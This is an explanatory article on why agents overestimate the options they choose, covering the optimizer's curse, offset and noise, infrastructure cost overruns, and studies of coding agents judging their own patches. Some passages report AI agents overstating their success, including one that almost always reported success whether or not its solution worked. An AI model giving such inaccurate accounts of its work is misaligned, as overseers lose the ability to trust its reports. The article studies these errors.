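# Diagnosing Whether an Agent's Overestimation Comes from Noise or from Systematic Error

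## What kinds of error can make an agent overestimate its chosen action?

When an agent estimates the value of several actions and takes the one with the highest estimate, that action tends to be worth less than the agent estimated. Organisation theorists and decision analysts have written about this overestimation since the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers have since measured it in game-playing programs and in language models that rewrite their own instructions. Random error can cause it, because the agent is more likely to choose an action whose value it happened to overestimate. Systematic error, which recurs every time the agent makes an estimate, can also cause it.

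Suppose a software agent has to speed up a web service. It drafts four plans, scores each in points of value, and carries out plan B, which it scored at 73. The engineers then measure the service under load and find an improvement worth 52 points. Each plan is an option, and 73 is the estimate for option B. The evaluator is whatever produces the estimates. Here it is the agent itself, but in other systems it is a value function, a reward model or a second language model acting as judge.

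The true value of an option is the figure that a study with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) uses this definition for business decisions. Nobody can run such a study, so people rely on gold labels, which are trusted measurements of true value such as the engineers' load test, a hidden test suite or an expert's judgement. A single gap of 21 points between estimate and gold label could be bad luck. An agent overestimates when its estimates exceed the gold labels on average, over many decisions.

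### Three parts of the error

The estimate of option i is the sum of its true value and three errors:

estimate of i = q_i + b + d_i + ε_i

Here q_i is the true value, and the common offset b raises or lowers all the estimates in a decision by the same amount. A kitchen scale that includes the bowl's weight has this kind of offset. So does the tough judge in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, whose sentences are longer on average than a lenient colleague's.

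The repeatable option-specific error d_i is the part of the error that is specific to option i and recurs whenever the same evaluator scores it. For example, an estate agent who is too fond of old fireplaces will overvalue a house that has one each time he values it, and will repeatedly undervalue the plain house next door. Across a large pool of options, d averages zero because b includes any error that all options share.

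Occasion noise ε_i is a new random error in each estimate. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Similarly, a language model that samples its answers at random can give the same essay two different scores.

For the four plans, the sum might look like this. The agent sees only the last column.

| Plan | True value q | Offset b | Repeatable error d | Occasion noise ε | Estimate |
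|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | +5 | −4 | −3 | 56 |
| B | 52 | +5 | +7 | +9 | 73 |
| C | 44 | +5 | +2 | −8 | 43 |
| D | 39 | +5 | −5 | +2 | 41 |

The average error over the four plans is 5 points, which is just the offset, but the error on the chosen plan is 21 points. The agent passed over plan A, which was worth 6 points more than the plan it chose.

An overestimate can come from three kinds of error: noise, the offset b, and the repeatable error d. The common division into noise and systematic error groups b and d together, because both remain when the same evaluator scores again. The offset is also the same for every option. The repeatable error is systematic for any one option, since plan B gets its extra 7 points at every scoring, but it looks random across options, raising some scores, lowering others, and averaging zero.

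The literature has not settled on a name for this middle case. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of hiring panels, juries and leaderboards, uses "bias" for any error that stays with an evaluator and "noise" for error that changes from one occasion to the next. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book on human judgement, use "pattern noise" for an individual judge's lasting reactions to particular cases. Other writers use one term for all error. For example, *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), a method for agents that improve programs and prompts, models a candidate's measured score as its true utility plus ε. This model can explain why the top score tends to be too high, but it cannot show whether the same candidate would get the same inflated score if measured again.

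Whether an error counts as d or ε also depends on what changes when the candidates are scored again. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it does better on a small set of test questions. A rewrite can do well because the questions happen to suit it. If each scoring used new questions, that luck would be occasion noise (ε). But the loops, like most such systems, reused the same questions, so the luck is a repeatable error (d) for as long as the model answers the same way. Hu and Tang's model also has an error that corresponds to b, which all the candidates in a round share because they face the same questions and the same current version of the instructions.

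### How large the parts are in practice

The offset appears without any selection in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Coding agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, with a success rate of 35%. It was 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, with a success rate of 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, with a success rate of 27%. Each reviewer saw only one patch, so the gap can't come from choosing patches with lucky scores. It is mostly the mean of b, since d and ε largely cancel over a hundred tasks.

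*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a rare measurement of all three parts at once. Twelve language models each scored the same 977 Portuguese-language student essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Differences in the judges' general severity made up 16.7% of the variance in the scores (a standard deviation of about 64 points), judges' particular reactions to particular essays 14.3% (about 59 points), and differences between repeated scorings of one essay by one judge 7.8% (about 43 points). Eleven of the twelve judges scored below the human reference, so this isn't an example of overestimation, but it shows that the three errors occur together and that the repeatable error on particular essays can be larger than the noise. That error may exceed 59 points, because the calculation counts any error that all twelve judges made about the same essay as essay quality.

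The same experiment suggests that b and ε have separate sources. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's output partly random, and traced 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats to that setting, depending on the judge. Lowering the temperature to zero changed each judge's average severity by at most 9 points.

### The optimizer's curse

The gap of 21 points on plan B is far larger than the offset because the agent picked the plan with the highest estimate, and a plan with a large positive error is more likely to come out highest. Smith and Winkler call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. It is surprising because it arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that each option's estimate would equal its true value on average over many studies.

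*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's original examples and gives a short proof that choosing the option with the highest estimate can lead to overestimation on average, even when the estimates are unbiased. Here the winner is the option with the highest estimate, the best option is the one with the highest true value, and an option's error is its estimate minus its true value. The winner's estimate minus the best option's true value is at most the winner's error, because the winner's true value is no higher than the best option's. It is also at least the best option's error, because the best option's estimate is no higher than the winner's. The winner's error is therefore always at least as large as the best option's error. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so if they are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero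 and the winner's error averages zero or more. The winner's average error is above zero if errors sometimes lift another option into first place.

Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration has three options whose true values are all exactly zero. The estimates are unbiased and independent, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Taking the highest estimate then means taking the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution, and the average of that largest draw is 0.85. The decision maker should expect a disappointment of 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates, although nothing is wrong with any estimate taken singly. (With more options the figure rises, a matter for a later section.)

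Equal options are the worst case. If one option is clearly better than the rest, errors seldom change the winner and there is less for the choice to favour. Smith and Winkler worked this out for three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but an error in their simulation made the published disappointments too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them. Some of the values, in units of the error's standard deviation:

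| Separation Δ | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The correction matters to anyone who expects real differences between options to eliminate the overestimation. At a separation of 1.0, the agent picks the best option almost three times out of four and still overestimates its choice by more than half a standard deviation. Ben-Haim's notes, dated twelve years after the correction, still reprint the uncorrected table.

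The common offset, an error shared by all the options, does not contribute to the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler show this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75% of cases, and the agent will choose one that is. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. Their practical example is a set of plans for one oil field that all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. A wrong guess shifts the estimates for all the plans together, so choosing the highest estimate does not select for that error. An offset that is positive on average does cause overestimation, but by the same amount whether the agent takes the best-rated option or picks at random.

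Repeatable error makes an agent overestimate its chosen action in the same way noise does. An example comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns the value of actions by trial. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, takes the maximum over estimated action values at every step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) built an example with ten actions that all have the same true value in any given situation. They fitted a curve to each action's value, using exact true values at a handful of points and leaving out a different pair of points for each action. Nothing in the procedure is random, so a second run would give the same errors. The highest of the ten estimates was still above the true value almost everywhere.

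They also proved a general lower bound on the overestimate. Suppose m actions are equally good, their errors add up to zero, and the average squared error is a positive number C. Then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors and whether or not they are independent. The four values of d in the table of plans, +7, +2, −4 and −5, add up to zero and have an average square of 23.5. If the plans were equally good and there were no offset or noise, the bound would be 2.8 points and the actual overestimate would be 7. In Arbuzov's model, too, the overestimation of the selected item depends on the variance of the score's whole error, not only on that of the occasion noise.

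The highest-rated option can still be a sensible choice even if its value is overestimated. Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) says the problem is an overly optimistic estimate of the net value, not bad decisions. That holds as long as the estimates are all about equally trustworthy. A commenter under the LessWrong forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example where they are not, using ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine have large random errors, and the highest reads 60, but each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets 15 fewer coins than the label promised and 5 fewer than the accurately labeled box holds.

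### A running example, and reliability

We rarely know a real evaluator's errors, so an invented evaluator with exactly known errors is useful. Its values are in points, like those of the four plans, and the four quantities are independent and normally distributed.

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value q | any | 10 | 100 |
| Common offset b | 5 | 4 (between decisions) | 16 |
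| Repeatable error d | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| Occasion noise ε | 0 | 8 | 64 |

The tests in the later sections recover these numbers from data that an investigator could collect. An option picked at random is overestimated by 5 points on average. The offset varies between decisions and is negative in about one in ten. Real evaluators can show a similar shift when their makers update them. In Sunkavalli's experiment, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points out of 1000.

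How far an agent can trust the differences between its estimates depends on their reliability, written λ. This is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences in value. Within one decision the offset is the same for all options and adds nothing to the variance, which leaves

λ = 100 / (100 + 36 + 64) = 0.5

On average, half of a plan's lead over its pool's average is real, so a plan that scores 20 points above that average can be expected to be 10 points better. Shrinkage, one of the remedies, is a correction based on this fact.

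A reliability of 0.5 is not a pessimistic assumption. Hu and Tang chose the best of four rewrites by its score on 16 questions, then measured its lead over the round's average on questions that had played no part in the choice. In nine settings, this real lead was between 1% and 51% of the lead on the original 16. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) seems to give a figure even closer to 0.5. Two small GPT models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, with 55.3% of the variance between questions and 44.7% between repeated scorings of the same question. The paper attributes the larger share to genuine differences in quality. That is too generous, because a judge who always overrates long answers also creates consistent differences between questions. The experiment measured repeatability, which counts d as if it were signal. In the running example, repeatability within a decision would be (100 +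 36)/200, or 0.68, well above the reliability of 0.5.

The example assumes that errors are independent of true value, but they may not be. In a second set of essays, each scored by two trained human raters, Sunkavalli found that on two of four writing tasks, all eleven judges still available marked strong essays down more than weak ones, relative to the human scores. The third task showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. When an evaluator compresses the scale like this, a single b cannot describe the shift, and part of it will appear in d.

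### Why the cause matters

Correcting one kind of error can leave another unchanged. Suppose the agent in the first example learns that its scores run 5 points high and subtracts 5 from each. Plan B's score falls to 68, which is still 16 points too high and still the highest. Suppose instead that the agent averages many scores for each plan, which removes the noise. Plan A then scores 59 and plan B scores 64, which is 12 points above its true value, so the agent makes the same choice with more confidence. Plan A ranks first only if both d and ε are removed.

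Sunkavalli's essay judges behaved much like this. Repeated scoring made their scores more stable but no more accurate. Subtracting each judge's average offset, measured on 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant can't remove. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar limit when they told the reviewing agents to look for bugs instead of asking them whether the patch was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that failed. Its average estimate moved closer to the actual success rate, but it was no better at telling good patches from bad ones.

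The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who knows about the optimizer's curse might attribute GPT-5.2-Codex's 38-point gap to selection and have the agent compare fewer patches before choosing. That would not change the gap, because each reviewer was given only one patch.

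## Does the overestimation remain on gold-labelled options that nobody selected?

The optimizer's curse arises only when someone chooses options by their estimates. If investigators draw options at random, they don't favour those with positive errors. Over many draws, the repeatable errors (d) and the occasion noise (ε) cancel, and any overestimation that remains is the average of the common offset b.

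To run this test, investigators keep every option the agent drafts and scores, including the ones it rejects. They draw one option at random from each decision, obtain a gold label for it, and subtract the label from the agent's estimate. The test result is the average of these differences, which is 5 points in the running example.

Every option drawn needs a label. If the engineers skip plans that look hopeless or cost too much to try, the estimates may influence which plans are included, which would reintroduce selection. The options should also come from many decisions. In the running example, the offset varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 4 points, but a hundred plans from a single decision would all share the same offset.

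Investigators who also label the chosen options can split the overestimation into a part from the offset and a part from choosing. If the agent in the running example chooses among four plans, the highest estimate is on average 14.6 points above the mean of its pool. At a reliability of 0.5, half of that lead, or 7.3 points, is error from choosing. The 5-point offset brings the total overestimation to 12.3 points. Investigators would need to score the chosen plans a second time to learn how much of the 7.3 points is repeatable error and how much is noise.

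### How many labels the test needs

With one random option from each of 100 decisions, the errors have a variance of 16 + 36 + 64 = 116, which is a standard deviation of 10.8 points. The standard error of their average is a tenth of that, or about 1 point. If the true offset is 5 points, about 95% of such tests would give a result between 3 and 7, which is enough to distinguish it from zero. If the same 100 options came from only ten decisions, the standard error would be 1.6 points. If they all came from one decision, it would be 4.1 points, which would make the test nearly useless.

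These figures assume that the gold labels are exact values. Often a label is only a pass or a fail, and the agent's estimate is a probability of success. If the agent gives a patch a 70% chance, its estimate is 30 points too low if the patch works and 70 points too high if it fails, so we can learn almost nothing about the offset from a single task. A pass/fail outcome with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is one half. The standard error over 100 tasks is then about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an offset of 30 or 40 points easily but too large to detect one of 5 points reliably. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,500 labels.

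### Why records of chosen options cannot replace the test

An evaluator with no offset would also overestimate its winners by 12.3 points if its errors had a standard deviation of 14.5 points instead of the running example's 10. Someone who sees only the winners cannot tell the two evaluators apart, although the one in the running example overestimates the average plan by 5 points and the other by zero.

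Organisations often have cost records only for the options they selected. A city that builds one of four proposed tram lines, for example, never learns what the other three would have cost. Transport researchers have long disagreed about what to conclude from these records.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected the best-known set of estimates and outcomes. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compares them for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 24% for roads, 40% for railways and 85% for dams. Railways also carried an average of 34% fewer passengers than estimated. On average, forecasters did not overestimate the cost of any of the eight types of investment. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that the main problem is bias, because random errors would cancel out.

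Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* that if the errors were honest, forecasters would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them. In their data, 86% of transport projects went over budget. The two root causes they name are optimism and deliberate underestimates by planners who want a project approved, and these can occur together.

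Honest errors do cancel over all the projects that anyone proposes. They need not cancel over the projects that governments build, as Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed with a model that assumes very little. Each project has a true payoff X and a predicted payoff Y, which depends on X and on a random error. The predictions are unbiased, so Y − X averages zero over all proposals. The authority carries out a project if g(Y − c, δ) is above zero. Here c is the payoff it requires, δ stands for everything else that affects the decision, and g rises with the predicted payoff. The prediction doesn't have to settle the matter, as long as it has some influence. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved four propositions:

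1. The authority overestimates, on average, the payoff of the projects it carries out.
2. The higher the required payoff c, the larger this overestimation.
3. If the error simply adds to the true payoff, the overestimation is smaller for projects that turn out better.
4. If better projects tend to get higher predictions, the selected projects are better on average than a random project, and the advantage grows with c.

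To prove the first two propositions, take projects with the same true payoff and the same δ. The authority selects those whose prediction error exceeds some cutoff, and the cutoff rises with c. The average of all errors above a cutoff rises with the cutoff, which gives proposition 2. When c is so low that every project passes, the average error is zero by assumption, so at any higher c it must be above zero, which is proposition 1.

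Proposition 3 is useful because investigators can check it using only finished projects. A mediocre project needs a lucky prediction to be selected, while an excellent one is selected without it, so selection should make disappointment worst among the mediocre projects. Finding that pattern would be evidence of selection, but it would not rule out a constant offset, since the pattern appears with or without one.

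Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated how large the effect might be using the 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as true and added unbiased random errors to both. A simulated planner then picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects had average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%. When the standard deviation was 50%, the overruns and shortfalls averaged about 30%.

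The overestimation grew when projects faced harder competition. Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list of projects ten times, set the standard deviation at 40% and had the planner choose the top tenth. The planner then underestimated costs by almost 40% and overestimated benefits by almost 30%. Overestimation also grew when they made the projects more alike. A survey of 21 studies of real projects had found average cost overruns between 0% and 50%, so selection among unbiased estimates can produce overruns of the usual size. An average overrun of 85%, as for dams, would require larger errors or stricter selection than Eliasson and Fosgerau used.

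The simulation uses assumed errors, so it shows what selection could do but doesn't establish what it did. Eliasson and Fosgerau say that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but cannot refute his conclusion, and that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

### Flyvbjerg's best reply, and a closer look at Sweden

In describing their data, Flyvbjerg and Bester concede that if governments carry out only the policies that look good on paper, the record will overstate benefits and understate costs even when the estimates are honest. They add that this is difficult and sometimes impossible to correct for, because a project that never happened has no final cost. Even so, they still infer bias from the averages in their conclusions.

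Flyvbjerg has a better reply that doesn't depend on averages. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed forecasters in the 1980s. One admitted to repeatedly raising a project's passenger figures and lowering its costs to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. More than a decade later, Flyvbjerg and two co-authors heard much the same from other planners. One said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it difficult to tell the politicians. Selection cannot explain such statements. The interviews show that some forecasters lower their cost estimates on purpose, but not how many do so or how much of an average overrun they cause.

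Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, came closer to a test on unselected options. He followed 292 projects that appeared in at least two successive Swedish national plans from 2010 to 2022, starting when each first entered a plan and including those still unfinished. After adjustment for construction prices, the cost estimates rose by almost 60% on average between first inclusion and readiness to start building, then changed little. The average rise from the go-ahead decision to the final cost was 7% in these data, and 4% in a partly overlapping set of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022.

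The government usually drops fewer than a handful of projects from the plan at each revision, so selection after entry can't account for the 60% rise. A low early estimate does help a project into the plan, however, so selection at entry can account for part of it. Some of the rise also comes from planners adding content or raising standards along the way, so that the finished project differs from the one first estimated. The 60% is a mixture of offset, selection and redesign, and Eliasson's data do not separate them.

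The distribution of the increases suggests a possible cause of the offset. Estimates rose for about 70% of projects, but for half of all projects the increase was 20% or less, and a minority with extreme increases pulled the average up. The most common change was close to zero. Eliasson suggests that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost instead of its average cost. If surprises mostly raise costs, a planner who always reports the most likely cost will underestimate on average without being optimistic or dishonest.

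In the running example, this would still be an offset. The unselected-options test measures the size of b but does not identify its cause. Eliasson writes that nobody knows whether optimism is an important contributor to cost overruns.

### Uniform uplifts

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, in which analysts look up how far past projects of the same type overran and raise the new estimate accordingly. This increase is called an uplift. Britain and Denmark have made the method mandatory. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a dozen independent evaluations that support its accuracy compared with other methods.

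Both sides agree that uplifts help with budgets. If an authority's chosen projects have cost 30% more than estimated, and it keeps choosing projects the same way, adding 30% will make the total about right whatever caused the overrun. So a successful uplift doesn't show what caused the overrun. Eliasson cites a study in which British overruns fell after the method was introduced, but raising every budget lowers measured overruns even if actual costs stay the same.

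A uniform uplift can't improve the choice of projects. Adding the same percentage to the cost of every project leaves their order unchanged, so an authority that can afford ten projects builds the same ten as before. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that uplifts improve selection only if they differ between classes of project and analysts know each class's bias in advance. A disappointed authority might instead demand a higher ratio of benefits to costs. By propositions 2 and 4, it would then build better projects but overestimate them by more.

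An uplift measured on chosen projects is also wrong for the rest. Suppose the agent in the running example learns that its winners fall short of their estimates by 12.3 points, and subtracts 12.3 from every estimate. Its estimates of winners are now right on average, but it underestimates a random plan by 7.3 points. The right correction for a random plan is 5 points, which the agent can learn only from unselected options.

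### Coding agents that forecast their own success

Software agents are easier to test than railways because a benchmark can supply a gold label for every attempt. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes 107 lines in about four files. The reviewing agents each judged one finished patch, and they overestimated the success rates of all three models.

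| Model | Average estimate | Success rate | Gap (points) | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 | 4.4 |

Each gap is at least seven times its standard error, so chance doesn't explain the gaps. Selection doesn't explain them either, because the agents did not pick the tasks and every patch was included regardless of its estimate.

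Selection during patch writing is unlikely to be the main cause of the overestimation. A coding agent tries out ideas and keeps those that look right to it, and a reviewer built on the same model may miss the same mistakes. But two other results from the experiment count against this explanation. Agents that could only read the task and the existing code, before anyone had written a patch, were also overconfident, with Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaging 99%. Reviewers also overestimated patches by a different company's model. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than others' patches, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

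One task suggests how seeing a finished patch can raise an estimate. The task required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name that the browser's engine expected. The reviewer saw a patch with plausible code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in business software, where an agent almost always reported success whether or not its solution was correct. The paper attributes this to one-sided feedback, since the agent gets an error message when its code won't run but not when it breaches company policy.

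The offset also depends on when the agent makes the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues had agents judge unfinished work at three points. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which is 10 points below its success rate. The estimates barely distinguished attempts that would succeed from attempts that would fail, with the two groups staying within 5 points of each other. The same model was 34 points too high when it reviewed finished patches and 10 points too low when it observed nearly finished ones, so an offset measured in one role can't be used to predict the offset in another.

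### A lower estimate or a better one

Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced the overestimation by up to 15 points, as measured by calibration error. Kaddour and colleagues computed this error by sorting the estimates into bands and averaging the absolute gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each band. The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

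A reviewer can improve like this in two ways. It can lower all its estimates by the same amount, which only removes some of the offset, or it can lower them more for failing patches, which also makes it better at telling good patches from bad ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for failing and working patches. Gemini 3 Pro lowered them by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 16 and 8.

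A standard measure of this ability is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. The added signal is plausible but unproven, because with only 100 tasks, neither model's extra reduction on failing patches was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

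Platt scaling is a simple form of recalibration that uses gold labels to fit a two-parameter S-shaped curve, which converts each estimate into a success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, applying it to the ordinary reviews lowered the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting, which also cost more than twice as much per patch. One would expect this result if most of the gap is a shift that all the estimates share.

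A reviewer can have a calibration error of only 0.01 and still be poor at choosing between patches. One that gave every patch a 35% chance would have an error of zero but would be useless for this purpose. GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews were not much better, with a 0.58 probability of rating a random success above a random failure. Platt scaling cannot help here because its rising curve keeps the estimates in the same order, as a uniform uplift does.

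### Newer models

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents built on newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, forecast how long a task would take them. The agents mostly predicted more time than they needed, whereas people usually predict too little. An agent that is overconfident about its success may therefore not be overconfident about its speed, so investigators have to measure the offset separately for each quantity the agent estimates.

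In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents misjudge their own scores and what changes the size of the error. Their agents had to find and run published scientific models, for example to predict how RNA molecules fold, and then state the score they expected. The agents were overconfident on average, and the smallest of three Qwen3.5 models was more overconfident than the two larger ones. Detailed task instructions sharply reduced both the average error and its spread, as did a tool that scored the current answer against the reference solution. Asking agents to verify their work did not have this effect, and more reasoning made almost no difference.

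These figures may reflect some selection. Wiedmann and colleagues could score only the answers that agents submitted in time. In half of the settings that required a forecast, the prompt also instructed the agent to submit only if its own check was convincing. An agent that follows this instruction applies a threshold to its own estimate, as the authority does in Eliasson and Fosgerau's model.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set an explicit threshold. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's forecasts for these averaged 61.7%, but it settled 9 of them (10.3%, 95% interval 5.5% to 18.5%).

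The gap of 51 points is close to Gemini 3 Pro's 55, but it is weaker evidence of an offset because the model kept only the problems it had rated highly, whereas Kaddour and colleagues drew the tasks themselves. A forecaster with no offset, whose estimates were pure noise around a true solve rate of 10% on every problem, could search through enough problems to fill a list with forecasts above 50%, and it would still solve only 10% of them. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did better than this forecaster would, giving a random success a higher forecast than a random failure 71% of the time. Selection probably explains some of the gap and an offset the rest, in unknown proportions. Khaitan and colleagues note that they have no data on problems rated below 50%. To measure the offset, someone other than the model would have to draw the conjectures and have the model forecast all of them.

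Published calibration scores often can't replace the unselected-options test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, reports calibration errors of about 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This measure ignores the sign of the error, so a model that is always underconfident can score the same as one that is always overconfident. The unselected-options test needs the average signed error, which anyone with the individual forecasts and outcomes can compute.

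### Errors that cancel in a random sample

A result of zero rules out only the offset. The ten-action example from van Hasselt and colleagues would pass this test, because its errors could sum to zero while the highest estimate was still too high.

The most dangerous errors are rare and large, because a random sample can easily miss them. Suppose one plan in a hundred contains a trick that makes an evaluator score it 60 points too high, and the evaluator scores every other plan 0.6 points too low, so that its errors average zero. Investigators who label 100 random plans have a 37% chance of drawing no trick plan, and even if they draw one or two, the average error will be within a point of zero. If an agent then chooses among 100 plans whose true values vary as in the running example, the pool will contain at least one trick plan in 63% of its decisions, and the agent will almost certainly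 choose one. It will overestimate its choices by about 38 points on average, even though the average error in the random sample would usually be close to zero.

A random sample contains some high-scoring options, which investigators can examine separately. In the running example, plans that score 20 points above their pool's average have scores that are on average 15 points too high, 5 from the offset and 10 from d and ε. But only about 8 in 100 random plans score at least that high, so the sample provides the least evidence about the options that an agent is most likely to choose. Khaitan and colleagues' data have the same limitation. Only one of the 87 forecasts was 90% or higher, and the model failed to settle that conjecture.

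## Does the overestimation grow with the number of options compared?

Investigators who have gold labels for a whole pool of options can simulate the agent's choice among different numbers of them. Overestimation grows with the number of options when the agent's errors differ between options, but it would stay the same if the only error were an offset shared by every option.

### How to run the test

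The investigators need a pool of options for one decision, such as a hundred plans for the same web service, with an estimate and a gold label for each. They draw a random subset of N plans, pick the one with the highest estimate and subtract its gold label from that estimate. They average this difference over many subsets, then repeat the procedure for other values of N and with pools from other decisions. At N = 1, the procedure is the same as the unselected-options test.

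The average over all possible subsets also has an exact formula. If we rank the M options in the pool from highest estimate to lowest, the option ranked r wins when a subset contains it and none of the options ranked above it. This happens with probability C(M − r, N − 1)/C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average overestimation is the sum of the options' errors, each multiplied by this probability.

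In the first example, the errors are 21 points for plan B, −2 for plan A, −1 for plan C and 2 for plan D. The agent overestimates its chosen plan by an average of 5 points when it considers a single plan, 9.7 when it compares two, 15.3 when it compares three and 21 when it compares all four. The two-plan average reflects that plan B wins half of the comparisons, plan A a third and plan C a sixth.

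The figure for all four plans comes from one choice and one label. Larger pools have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The top-rated plan in a pool of 100 is chosen from every subset that contains it, which is 16% of the subsets at N = 16 and half of them at N = 50. Drawing thousands of subsets from one pool therefore adds little information, and investigators should calculate the standard error from the variation between decisions. In the running example, one subset of 16 from each of 100 decisions gives the average overestimation with a standard error of about 0.9 points.

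Random subsets keep everything except N the same. An agent's ordinary records may not, because the agent might draft more plans for difficult tasks, where its offset could also be larger. The overestimation would then rise with the number of plans even if choosing among them added nothing to it.

The test needs gold labels because the highest estimate rises with N even when much of the rise is real. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, and published only the best one. In its simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. All of that rise would be overestimation if the versions were equally good, but part of it would be real improvement if they differed in quality, and we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

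### The expected curve

Let s² be the variance of the true values in a pool, and V the variance of d and ε together. If all of these are normally distributed and independent, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(s² + V). The highest of N estimates is on average m_N of these standard deviations above the pool's average, where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. A share s²/(s² + V) of this lead is real, which is the reliability λ. The remaining share, V/(s² + V), is error. Multiplying the error share by the lead and adding the offset gives

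average overestimation = b + m_N · V/√(s² + V)

Arbuzov derives the same result without the offset, in the form m_N · √(V(1 − λ)). One standard normal draw falls below a value z with probability Φ(z), so all N draws fall below z with probability Φ(z)^N. This gives m_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz, where φ is the standard normal density, and a computer can evaluate the integral.

In the running example, s² and V are both 100, so the formula is 5 + 7.07 · m_N.

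| Options compared (N) | m_N | Average overestimation | True value of the choice above the pool's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
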